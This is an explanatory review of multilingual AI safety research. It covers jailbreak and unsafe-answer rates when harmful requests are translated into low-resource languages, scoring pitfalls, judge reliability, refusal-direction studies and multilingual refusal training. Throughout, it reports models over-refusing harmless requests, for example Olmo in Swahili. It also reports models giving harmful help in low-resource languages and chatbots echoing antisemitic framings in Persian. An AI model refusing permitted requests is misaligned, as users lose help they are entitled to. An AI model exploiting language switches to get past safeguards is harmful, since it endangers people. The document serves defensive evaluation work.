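One question was whether American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike", a translation of a common Persian insult. Gemini's English answers identified the word as antisemitic, but its Persian answers mostly discussed national interests and strategy. Another question was whether President Trump was acting as a puppet for the Jews. In English, Grok replied that there was no credible evidence for this and that the idea echoed conspiracy theories. One of its Persian answers denied it only "in the strictest sense" and then described strong Israeli influence.

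ADL suggests that Persian text often uses such expressions without comment, whereas much English text explains why they are offensive. A model trained on both would learn to object mainly in English. This resembles a data void, but the missing material is criticism of an idea rather than reporting about an event.

The comparison has several weaknesses. ADL gives examples but no failure rates. Its researchers worked mainly from machine translations of the Persian answers, and a native speaker checked only 20. They knew the original language of each answer, unlike the assistants who compared GPT-3.5's answers for Waight and colleagues. ADL reports 800 answers, but its description of the test implies 640. Some questions also concern Israeli influence on American policy, and people disagree about when criticism on this subject becomes antisemitism.

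The differences in sources are easier to verify. ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links and its Persian answers none. The war had begun on 28 February, before the test started, but Gemini's Persian answers discussed American involvement as a future possibility. Its English answers named the war and mentioned American casualties.

ADL could not explain why the Persian answers were out of date. Most likely, the chatbots often searched the web for the English questions but answered the Persian ones from their training. Persian speakers would then be less exposed to new false pages, but they would also miss new reporting and corrections. The same could happen in Hausa, which has far less text online than Persian. An English question about the malaria drug might then trigger a search that finds the false Hausa page, while the same question in Hausa would not.

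## Tests of harmful requests in many languages

Researchers test how well a model refuses harmful requests in different languages by sending it the same requests in each language and measuring its unsafe answer rate, the share of requests it answers instead of refusing. Papers often call this the attack success rate. Early tests found very large gaps between English and low-resource languages. The gaps in recent tests are usually smaller, and some models now fail most often in English.

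### The first results, from 2023 and 2024

Yong, Menghini and Bach found in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) that GPT-4's unsafe answer rate rose from under 1% in English to 79% in low-resource languages. The rate stayed below 15% in high-resource languages, according to the review by Lemofouet and colleagues.

That same month, *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 requests in each of ten languages, including English, Chinese, Swahili and Javanese. Requests in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to get a harmful answer as those in high-resource languages. When the researchers simulated a user deliberately trying to defeat the safety training, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers 81% of the time and GPT-4 41% of the time.

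A year later, *SORRY-Bench* (2024) found less uniform results when it compared English with Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi, among other languages. Weak models such as Vicuna complied with harmful requests less often in these three languages than in English, by 20 to 58 percentage points, apparently because they didn't understand the languages well enough. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma, which did, complied more often, by 20 to 60 points. GPT-4o's rate changed by less than 4 points in any language. A model seems to be most dangerous in a language it knows well enough to be useful but in which its safety training doesn't yet work.

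### Which languages the tests cover

Later tests have added languages slowly. In their review, Lemofouet and colleagues list XSafety, with 28,000 items in 10 languages, and tests in 12, 14 and 17 languages. Researchers have also built several tests for Southeast Asia, two for South Asia and one for Kazakh. The review includes only three for African languages, one of which is Faruna's test in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. Two more appeared in October 2026: *AfriGuard* (2026) and *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), which covers Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin.

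The review includes only studies written in English, so it may have missed local work. It also found that most test sets are translations from English. A translated test set won't contain dangers specific to one place, like the toxic local products that a model presented as safe in Hausa. Many Africans mix languages in everyday conversation, and researchers seldom test models on such mixed language.

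*IndicSafe* (2026) tested ten models with 6,000 prompts grounded in South Asian culture, in 12 languages of the region. Of the 60,000 replies, 50.5% were safe, 18.7% were unsafe, 18.4% were refusals and 12.4% were ambiguous. Results varied widely by model, with 49.5% of Qwen's replies unsafe and 84% of Grok-3's safe. The test covered only South Asian languages, so it can't show whether the models would have done better in English.

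### Rates in recent models

*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) tested 14 models in July 2026 with 670 prompts in each of four languages, including English. It compares the English score with the average for all four languages, which understates the gap between English and the other three because the average includes English. The last column below excludes English from the average. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

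| Model | English | Other three languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose refusals fell so steeply in Faruna's West African test, has the largest gap of the 14 models. Among most of the others, scores differ far more between models than between languages. The perfect scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are encouraging, but a perfect score doesn't rule out a small gap, and the test's four languages leave out almost every low-resource one.

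Tests in smaller languages have found wider gaps, mostly in older or cheaper models. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* found that GPT-4o mini gave unsafe answers 18% of the time in English and 41% in Yoruba. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate was nearly the same in every language. Aya 101's rate was 35 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English, but the researchers warn against treating such a drop as safety without a further check, because a model can't help with a request it doesn't understand.

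*RedVox* (2026) tested eight systems with spoken requests in five languages. The unsafe rate was 5.1% in English and 10.0% in the other languages. Voxtral, an open model, reached 28% in Spanish and French, so safety can be poor even in languages with plenty of text online. OpenAI's GPT-realtime2 was the safest system, although 9.9% of its replies were safe only because it had misunderstood the speaker.

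*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint test in which AI safety institutes and government offices from several countries, led by Singapore's, gave Mistral Large and Gemma 2 more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and deliberate attempts to defeat safeguards. The models did worst on the attempts to defeat safeguards, especially outside English, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers.

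### Four reasons for an unsafe answer

The rate of unsafe answers alone doesn't show why a model gave an unsafe answer in Swahili. The model may be unsafe in every language, or the request may be one that most models fail to refuse. Models may generally have difficulty with Swahili. Or this particular request may get unsafe answers only in Swahili, perhaps because it was badly translated.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separated these causes with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. An examiner can use it to tell a weak pupil from a hard question, because the pupil also answers other questions and other pupils answer the same one. Here the pupils are models, the questions are harmful requests, and a refusal is the right answer. The formula is

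P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The four main factors are

- θ, how safe the model is overall
- β, how hard the request is to refuse in English
- γ, how much harder the language makes refusal in general
- τ, how much harder this request is in this language, beyond what β and γ predict

The result also depends on δ, which allows for a model that is unusually safe or unsafe in one language, and α, which reflects how well a request separates safe models from unsafe ones. In English, γ, τ and δ are all zero.

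If a model has θ = 3, a request has β = 1, and α is 1, the model answers safely in English with probability σ(2), or 88%. If γ is 0.3 for Swahili and τ is 0.7 for this request, the probability falls to σ(1), or 73%. Most of the drop comes from τ, so a developer should check this request and its translation before attributing the drop to the model's Swahili.

The researchers asked every question in MultiJail ten times. They tested 16 models at up to four settings for how random the output is, for a total of 61 configurations and 1.9 million responses. They used GPT-5.2 to judge the responses, and on a sample of 300, its verdicts of safe or unsafe matched those of two of the researchers 93% to 97% of the time. Native speakers helped with Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and the researchers relied on Google Translate for the other languages.

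In Javanese, 44% of requests were harder for models to refuse than the language alone would explain, as were 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. These requests were more often about theft, property crime or weapons than about abstract harms such as discrimination. Models also responded less predictably in low-resource languages, sometimes refusing a request on one attempt and answering it on the next. Testing each request only once will therefore be least reliable in those languages.

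### Models that fail most often in English

The biggest surprise was that 22 of the 61 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

| Family | Range of unsafe answer rates | Configurations most vulnerable in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 4.2–6.6% | none |
| Claude | 2.3–4.4% | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini | 3.5–11.8% | none |
| Grok | 5.3–28.1% | all 16 |
| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% | all 4 |

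Grok's 16 configurations gave unsafe answers to an average of 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. For the eight that don't reason before answering, the averages were 35.4% and 18.8%. GPT models often had their highest rates of unsafe answers in Swahili or Javanese, which is consistent with the older studies.

The figure of 22 overstates how widespread the reversal is. Nearly three-quarters of the group is Grok, and four settings of one model are not four independent pieces of evidence. The finding shows that English isn't always the best-protected language, but not that speakers of small languages are now safer in general.

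Nobody has yet explained the reversal. Incomprehension does not fully account for it in Grok. Zhang and colleagues found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of Grok's cases, and after they corrected for it, Grok's English rate was still 6 to 9 points higher than its rate in any low-resource language. MultiJail's requests might also work best in English because people wrote them in English. The researchers doubt this because 22 of 53 configurations showed the same reversal on XSafety, which other researchers had put together differently. The same number showed it on MultiJail, but eight GPT configurations showed it only on XSafety and eight Grok ones only on MultiJail.

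*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* also used MultiJail but reports different results for DeepSeek. Researchers read every reply themselves, and English had the lowest rate of harmful replies for every model. DeepSeek gave harmful replies to 13.0% of requests in Swahili and 17.4% in isiZulu, and no other model passed 10%. These results are hard to reconcile with the other study's overall rate of about 3%, which was highest in English. Different people or models judged the replies in the two studies, and the versions of DeepSeek may also have differed. Chance could also explain the results, since the percentages would fit as few as 3 and 4 harmful replies out of 23, and the differences between languages were not statistically significant for any single model.

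### A test of 79 languages

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) reports the broadest recent test, which put harmful requests to ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. It counts only requests that a model handled safely in English, because a model that answers a harmful request in every language has a general safety problem, and counting its answer in Zulu would make the failure look specific to Zulu.

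Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 20 of 100 requests in English and to 30 of the same requests in Zulu. If 16 of those 30 are among the 80 it handled safely in English, the bypass rate is 16 out of 80, or 20%. The other 14 are not counted because they were unsafe in both languages.

Mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9% for the best model to 44.4% for the worst. These are much higher than most of the rates that Zhang and colleagues found, but the two kinds of rate measure different things. In the example, the model also handled 6 requests safely in Zulu after failing on them in English. The bypass rate ignores these, so it can't show a reversal like Grok's. It would also be above zero even if language made no difference, because a model that answers unpredictably will sometimes fail on a second attempt in English too. Each model's rate of such failures in English would be a useful baseline.

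Software that translates into very small languages sometimes produces repeated or meaningless text, and a model's reply to such text is weak evidence of its safety. Failures were concentrated in certain language families, and the pattern was similar across models, but Migone found that this pattern was confounded with garbled translation. The languages that seem least safe may partly be the ones that software translates worst. Differences between models are better evidence, since bad translation alone should not make one model fail where another doesn't. These differences remained after all of Migone's controls.

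This makes an earlier commercial analysis less convincing. Welo Data (2025), a company that supplies data for AI development, reported that unsafe answers rose most in the Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan families, which include many African languages. In the hate and discrimination category, the rate of unsafe answers was under 10% in English but between 40% and 50% in several low-resource languages. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) gives the size of the analysis as 210,000 pairs of model and prompt. The large sample doesn't solve the problem if poor translation affects whole families of languages.

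The ranking of the ten models isn't reliable either. Migone calculated the bypass rate from the same replies in three ways that should all estimate the same quantity, but nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the formula. A buyer looking for the safest model for Hausa speakers could therefore get a different answer from each formula.

### How one set of replies can give five rates

An invented example shows how much scoring can matter. A tester sends a model 100 harmful requests in English. The model refuses 90 and gives harmful answers to 10. The tester then uses software to translate the requests into Hausa. Twenty of them lose their harmful meaning in translation, and the model gives harmless answers to those. Of the remaining 80, it refuses 56, gives harmful answers to 12, and replies to the last 12 with garbled or irrelevant text.

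| How the tester scores the Hausa replies | Calculation | Unsafe answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except a refusal is unsafe | 44 of 100 | 44% |
| Only harmful answers are unsafe | 12 of 100 | 12% |
| Only harmful answers are unsafe, but the judge reads Hausa badly and misses half | 6 of 100 | 6% |
| Only harmful answers are unsafe, without the 20 mistranslated requests | 12 of 80 | 15% |
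| The same, also without the 12 garbled replies | 12 of 68 | 18% |

The English rate is 10% under all of these rules, but the choice of rule can make the model look four times as dangerous in Hausa as in English, or safer in Hausa. The best estimate for Hausa is probably 15%. It excludes mistranslated requests, which no longer test the model's safety, but includes garbled replies and counts them as harmless because they give the person nothing to use.

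Two tests of Llama 3.1 8B produced very different results for Yoruba. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a failure. The model failed on an average of about 8% of requests in English and four other high-resource languages, and on 100% in Yoruba. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) used a classifier to label replies as safe or unsafe. With 75 requests per language, it found no unsafe replies in English and 5 to 8 in each of five other languages, including Yoruba, so the Yoruba rate was at most 10.7%.

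The scoring rule could explain much of the difference between the two tests, but it may not explain all of it, because they also used different requests and translation software. Ifebi and colleagues screened out incoherent replies by checking their language, length and characters, but a fluent reply unrelated to the request would pass those checks and count as a failure.

In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, people read every reply and put unrelated ones in a separate category. Language affected how often models gave unrelated replies, but had no clear effect on how often they gave harmful ones. Faruna counted refusals for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so some of the drop in Hausa may come from confused replies rather than harmful ones.

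Even so, the smaller gap in the *Translational Note* is unlikely to be due to chance. The five languages together had 35 unsafe replies out of 375, or 9.3%. If the true English rate were that high, 75 safe replies in a row would occur less than once in a thousand tries.

### Errors in translation

Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate 945 of MultiJail's translations, in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. About 11% had noticeable problems, although professional-quality translation was supposed to be one of the dataset's strengths. One translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so bad translations distorted the results for a few requests without creating the general pattern. The same can't be assumed of Migone's test, which used machine translation into 78 low-resource languages, a much more error-prone method.

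An accurate translation can also change a request. The native speakers reviewed 30 accurate translations with extreme values of τ and found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution that means little elsewhere. Because the sample was just 30 translations, Zhang and colleagues treat these mismatches only as a possible cause of the extreme values.

Testing models with requests that are translated but not adapted to each country can overstate the danger as well as understate it. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a test of open models in 59 languages, compared the two kinds of request on four models in eight languages. Adapted requests produced more unsafe answers from Apertus-8B in every language, but fewer from the other three models in most languages. This gives reason to doubt the *Translational Note*'s argument that its own rates are a lower bound because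 its requests were only machine-translated.

### Judges that read some languages badly

Few researchers can pay people to read thousands of replies in dozens of languages, so most use another model as the judge. In the joint government test, the automated judge disagreed with human experts most in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese has a great deal of text online, so a judge can be unreliable in high-resource languages too.

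Specialised safety classifiers have the same weakness. *AfriGuard* tested how well they sort prompts into safe and unsafe, using a score that penalises both missed harm and false alarms. Nearly half of the classifiers scored 53.1% or less in African languages. A classifier that claims to cover many languages may still do badly. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that one recent classifier claims to cover 119 languages, and that training data for such tools relies heavily on machine translation of English examples.

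Translating replies into English for the judge changes the results but doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), a judge labelled 46.6% of 163 Igbo replies as harmful in the original and 57.1% in translation. Its label changed from harmless to harmful for 31 replies and from harmful to harmless for 14. The judge may have missed harm in the Igbo text, or the translation may have made vague replies sound more definite. Igbo speakers would need to check the replies to determine which happened.

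That study also gave models a web page to work from, in English or in translation. Commercial developers' models refused 49.1% of harmful requests when the page was in English and 43.2% when it was in another language. In 9.0% of the replies about translated pages, the models mentioned trouble with the language, which a careless judge could mistake for a safety refusal. When a chatbot searches the web, both the language of the source and the language of the question can affect whether it refuses.

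### Refusing harmless requests

A model could score 0% on any of these tests by refusing everything. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 requests as harmless or mostly harmless. In one of these, the user asks how to protect their own credit card details from misuse by criminals. A model that refused to answer would be counted as safe.

Some newer tests therefore include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested two small open models in English and 11 other languages. One model refused harmful requests about equally often in most languages, but it wrongly refused 6.4% of harmless requests in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. A test that measured only unsafe answers would have missed this difference.

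## How far English safety training carries over

Testing a model with harmful requests shows how often it fails in a language, but not why. A model trained to refuse a request in English may not detect that the same request is harmful in Hausa, or it may detect the harm and answer anyway. Some researchers have tried to tell these failures apart by measuring signals inside models. Others have tested how much extra training can fix.

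### Measuring the signal to refuse

While a model processes a request, each layer holds an internal state, which is a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers average these lists over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract. The result is the refusal direction:

*r* = average state for harmful requests − average state for harmless requests

Suppose a state had only two numbers, and the English averages were (6, 4) for harmful requests and (2, 1) for harmless ones. Subtracting the second from the first gives a refusal direction of (4, 3). If the corresponding averages in a second language were (1, 5) and (3, 2), the difference would be (−2, 3). The model would separate harmful from harmless requests in both languages, but in different directions.

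The share of the English signal that the second language retains is

share = 100 × (*r*_second · *r*_English) / (*r*_English · *r*_English)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Here the top is (−2 × 4) + (3 × 3) = 1 and the bottom is 16 + 9 = 25, so the share is 4%. A language with the full English signal would score 100%, and a negative score means the difference points partly the opposite way. A model may still be able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones when the share is low. In the example, the gap in the second language is about 70% as large as the English one.

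### One direction in many languages

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that a direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses requests in English. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, extended this work to 14 languages by translating the same harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 others. The refusal directions they compared were roughly parallel, even for languages as different as German, Chinese and Thai.

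They also showed that the direction affects what models do. Adding the English direction to the internal states of Google's Gemma 2 9B cut its unsafe answer rate to zero in most languages. In Yoruba, the only language of the 14 with very little text online, the rate fell from 58% to 28%. These tests used only harmful requests, so they don't show how many harmless ones the model would have started to refuse.

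Yoruba was an exception from the start, because Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 82.9% of harmful requests in that language, compared with 29.2% in Korean and 1.9% in English. The term "safety-aligned" in the paper's title is therefore important, because it limits the finding to languages in which models already refuse reliably. Before computing each direction, Wang and colleagues also dropped the harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse. The directions therefore come from cases in which safety training had at least partly worked, which favours agreement between languages.

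### Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reports a much weaker link to English in four African languages. Native speakers on the research team corrected machine translations of harmful requests, then reworded them to suit local usage. The table shows the share of the English signal that each language retained for the literal translations and for the adapted requests.

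| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |

The share is below 10% for every language and model except Swahili in Llama. Native speakers also found that Llama refused harmful requests better in Swahili than in the other three languages. But Mistral's score for Swahili is one of the lowest in the table, so the result depends on how the model was trained as well as on the language. The scores don't simply track how well a model handles a language. Twi is the only language with positive scores in all three models, although Qwen sometimes mistook it for Wolof and replied in French.

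These figures probably exaggerate the difference from English. Wang and colleagues translated a single set of harmless requests, whereas this team took its harmless text from different collections, including parallel sentences for Twi and instructions for Hausa. Some of the difference between the Hausa and English directions may therefore come from the topics and style of the harmless text. A control language would have helped. The researchers argue that no suitable one exists for models of this size, but Wang and colleagues had already found the shared direction in German and Thai in the same versions of Llama and Qwen. If German had also scored below 10% with the new method, that would have shown that the method was at fault.

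The scores in the table also come only from layer 16, and the signal may be stronger at other layers. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) compared refusal directions in Qwen 2.5 14B. At layer 30, where the English signal was clearest, the direction for Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, was almost at a right angle to the English one. The Bashkir direction was closest to the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction was closest at around layers 20 to 25.

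### A gradual decline

Ivanova repeated the method of Wang and colleagues in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, adding the English direction to see how far it would restore refusals. Her results suggest that languages don't divide neatly into those that share the English direction and those that don't.

| Language | Unsafe answer rate | After adding the English direction |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% |
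| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% |

The English rate was 4.9% without any change. Belarusian behaved much like English, and the direction computed from Belarusian requests also worked in the other languages. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik requests had no reliable effect in any language, including their own.

The number of speakers can't explain this order, since Tajik has more than Belarusian, but similarity to related languages may. Belarusian is close to Russian and uses the same alphabet, so a model can reuse much of what it learned from Russian text. Tajik is close to Persian but is written in Cyrillic, which makes the resemblance harder to detect, much as a difference in script seems to hinder the spread of facts. Results from three languages in one model aren't enough to confirm this explanation. Ivanova also checked the machine translations using her knowledge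 of Russian, Turkish and Persian, not of the three languages tested, and the rates include every reply that isn't a refusal, even confused ones.

### Adapting requests to local culture

In the study of the four African languages, adapting a request to local usage changed the retained share by at most about three percentage points. It lowered the share in Twi and Hausa in every model but had no consistent effect in Amharic or Swahili. Within each language, the directions for literal and adapted requests were almost identical.

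Some of the adaptations were slight, which makes this result less surprising. In one Swahili request for help opening a fake bank account, the only change was from *bandia* to *feki*, a more colloquial word for "fake". The result doesn't show how a model would treat a request built around a local scam or a slur with no English equivalent.

*How I Aligned Your Model* replaced general terms in requests with the names of local groups, places and events in 12 languages, leaving the rest of the wording unchanged. Apertus 8B, a Swiss open model, gave unsafe answers 11.2% of the time with general terms and 13.1% with local names. For Olmo 3.1 32B, a larger model, the rates were 14.0% with general terms and 13.3% with local names. But the two versions often got unsafe answers to different requests. Of the requests that got an unsafe answer in only one version, about 45% did so only with the local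 names. A developer who tests only translated requests could therefore estimate the overall rate about right and still miss many of the requests that get unsafe answers.

### Internal signals are not behaviour

The Hausa results show why a weak signal inside a model can't replace testing the model's answers. Hausa had the weakest overall link to English of the four African languages, but the researchers estimated that models would begin with a standard refusal to 3.6% of literal Hausa requests, compared with about 0.2% in each of the other three. If the internal measure predicted behaviour well, Hausa would have had the lowest refusal rate.

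The low 3.6% estimate counts only refusals that use a fixed list of phrases, such as "I'm sorry", or their translations, so it misses refusals worded differently. The reported averages also include no English requests for comparison. The researchers chose this measure because they consider automated judges unreliable in these languages. They describe their evidence as correlational and don't claim that the weak signals cause the failures.

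In one of the paper's examples, Mistral was asked in Swahili to find a buyer for stolen goods. It agreed to help, then produced a list that began with the word "goods". The paper cites this as proof that the model understood the request and only failed to refuse it, but the note attached to the example describes the model's understanding as limited.

How well a model separates harmful from harmless requests is also an imperfect guide to how reliably it refuses the harmful ones. Wang and colleagues scored this separation from −1 to 1, with higher scores when the two groups were tighter and more distinct. Llama 3.1 scored 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German, yet it failed to refuse 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Weak separation can't be the main reason for Llama's failures in Yoruba if separation is even weaker in German, where it refuses well.

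### Recognising harm without refusing

Ifebi and colleagues looked in a model's internal states for signals of harm that lie along a different direction from the English one. They paired 385 harmful requests with harmless ones of similar structure, translated both into 17 languages, and trained a simple classifier in each language to tell the two apart using those states. They scored the classifiers by how often a harmful request ranked above a harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

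In English and the 12 other languages with the most text, including Turkish, Hindi and Swahili, the classifiers scored at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards in all three models that Ifebi and colleagues tested. But the models still answered many of the harmful requests in some of these languages, and Qwen 2.5 7B failed to refuse 96% of them in Swahili. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the models represented the harm, but that the signal along the refusal direction was too weak to trigger a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifiers fell close to chance in the later layers, so the models seem to no longer represent the harm itself there.

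A model can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in a language that retains almost none of the English signal. In Swahili, where the model already has the information it needs, a developer might use examples of refusals to fix the model's failure to refuse. In Yoruba or Zulu, the model may first need to learn more of the language.

However, the classifiers may be detecting words about violence or theft rather than harm itself, because each harmless request was made by replacing the harmful phrase. A high score also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. The translations came from Google Translate, so some of the collapse in the smallest languages may reflect bad translations.

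### English-only preference training

Training studies can show whether the gap closes when a developer changes a model's training, while the internal studies examine models as they are. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained models on English examples only, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). In DPO, a model sees two outputs for the same prompt and learns to make the preferred one more likely than the other.

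After English safety training, the probability that mGPT, a small multilingual model, would continue a text with toxic language fell from 46.8% to 3.9% across 17 languages. The training also worked on three other families of models. It carried over best to languages in which a model could match English sentences with their translations, which again suggests that a model has to have learned a language before the training can carry over to it.

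This result was encouraging, since other studies at the time had found that safety training carried over poorly. But avoiding toxic language is a different task from refusing a harmful request. A model can describe how to commit fraud in polite words, and to refuse, it has to work out what the user wants. *How I Aligned Your Model* cites a 2026 study, RefusEU, in which refusal training in English alone carried over unevenly to other languages.

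### Training on refusals in 44 languages

Safety training could instead include examples in more languages, but these are hard to produce. Native speakers who can write harmful requests for testing are expensive to recruit, and language models often refuse to translate such requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* solves this by removing the harmful words before translation. A request becomes a template such as "Explain how to make [substance] at home", which a model will translate. Another step then fills the gap in the new language with an illegal drug for a harmful version or with soap for a harmless one. The model being trained learns to refuse the harmful version and answer the harmless one.

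The team used 2,000 English requests to produce training data in English and 43 other languages. Refusals supplied about a tenth of the training signal, answers to harmless requests about a sixth, and general instructions the rest. A second round of training used DPO on the model's own answers. The table shows the rate of unsafe answers before and after both rounds. The test requests came from a separate source and included 16 languages not used in training.

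| Language | In the training data | Apertus 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 43 languages | yes | 10.2% → 1.1% | 24.3% → 2.8% | 16.0% → 2.0% |
| Average of 16 languages | no | 11.0% → 2.3% | 15.1% → 3.3% | 16.0% → 2.1% |
| Swahili | yes | 13.9% → 1.4% | 20.3% → 1.0% | 16.8% → 2.6% |
| Yoruba | yes | 26.7% → 1.2% | 15.7% → 2.6% | 20.4% → 2.4% |
| Amharic | yes | 31.8% → 1.3% | 5.8% → 23.1% | 15.3% → 3.6% |
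| Hausa | no | 11.1% → 6.9% | 19.4% → 6.0% | 8.7% → 3.6% |
| Zulu | no | 12.4% → 9.7% | 16.7% → 3.2% | 26.9% → 6.4% |

Llama's starting rate in Yoruba is far below the 82.9% that Wang and colleagues found, at least partly because the judge here counted only replies that gave harmful help, rather than all non-refusals.

On average, the languages left out of training improved nearly as much as the trained ones, but many of them have a close relative in the training data. Bosnian, for instance, is very similar to Croatian and Serbian, and Galician to Portuguese. Hausa and Zulu, the only African languages left out, did worse. In Apertus, the other 14 left-out languages ended at an average of 1.4%, close to the 1.1% for trained languages, so Hausa and Zulu account for most of the remaining gap between the two groups. Swahili and Yoruba, which were in the training data, ended below both Hausa and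 Zulu in all three models.

Olmo's result in Amharic is an exception, since its rate of unsafe answers quadrupled. The team doesn't explain why. Olmo may have barely been able to write usable Amharic before the training, then learned to answer more clearly without learning to refuse.

The team also tested the models on MultiJail, which is a useful check because other researchers wrote its requests. The main test used the same template method as the training data.

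| Model | English | Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese | Arabic, Korean, Thai | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% → 0% | 1.4% → 0.4% | 4.1% → 0.5% | 4.3% → 1.7% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 0.3% → 0% | 0.4% → 0.6% | 0.8% → 0.6% | 3.4% → 1.6% |

The languages with the least text improved the most in Apertus v1.5. Their rates fell by more than half in both models but were still the highest.

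The models were trained on refusals in dozens of languages, so none of this shows that English training alone would have worked. The missing comparison is the same training with the same number of examples, all in English.

### The effect on harmless requests

The same training also changed how often models refused harmless requests. The table gives the average share they refused in languages other than English.

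| Model | Before | After the first round | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |

DPO repaired the damage in Apertus and most of it in Llama, but Olmo still refused about one harmless request in five. In Swahili, Olmo's refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 0.3% to 45.1%, so much of its apparent safety there reflects a tendency to refuse harmless requests too. Similarly, Apertus refused none of the harmless requests in Yoruba before the training and 27.3% afterwards.

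These rates may be too high. Safety experts who reviewed a sample agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. They often disagreed because a softened request still seemed dangerous. Some languages also had few usable test requests, so figures for individual languages are less reliable than the averages.

The training also reduced accuracy on school maths problems, from 84.0% to 68.5% in Llama and from 63.3% to 51.4% in Apertus. The team suspects that the first round changed the models too aggressively. Developers might avoid some of this loss by including the same examples in the original post-training.

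### Why an untrained model can look safe

A base model, which has had pretraining but no post-training, sometimes scores better on safety than the chatbot made from it. In Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 3.5% of the MultiJail requests, compared with 4.3% for the version trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. For Apertus, the figures were 2.6% and 3.6%.

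This is because a base model only continues text. Given a harmful question, it may add more questions, repeat a phrase or change the subject until it reaches the length limit. More than half of these models' replies reached that limit. A judge looking for harmful help finds none in such a reply and may count it as safe.

AfriqueQwen, a model with extra training on African languages but no safety training, responded differently to one dangerous request depending on the language. It answered the English version directly but replied to the Twi translation with an invented Bible verse that repeated the question. Much of the text available in low-resource languages is religious, which may explain the verse.

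A fairer test for a base model is to give it the start of a text and measure how toxic the continuation is. On one such multilingual test, the base version of Llama scored 48.2 and the trained version 4.4, where lower is safer. Training had made Llama capable of answering, and therefore of giving harmful answers, so a developer who looked only at the MultiJail results might wrongly conclude that safety training had made it slightly worse in low-resource languages.

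### A filter aimed at 100 languages

Developers can also put a filter in front of the model without changing the model itself. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) describe a small classifier that labels requests as safe or unsafe. They built it on XLM-R, an older model pretrained on text in 100 languages. They sorted those languages into eight groups by how similarly XLM-R represents them, then trained the filter on translated examples in one or two languages from each group, 13 languages in all. They call all 13 high-resource, although Swahili is among them.

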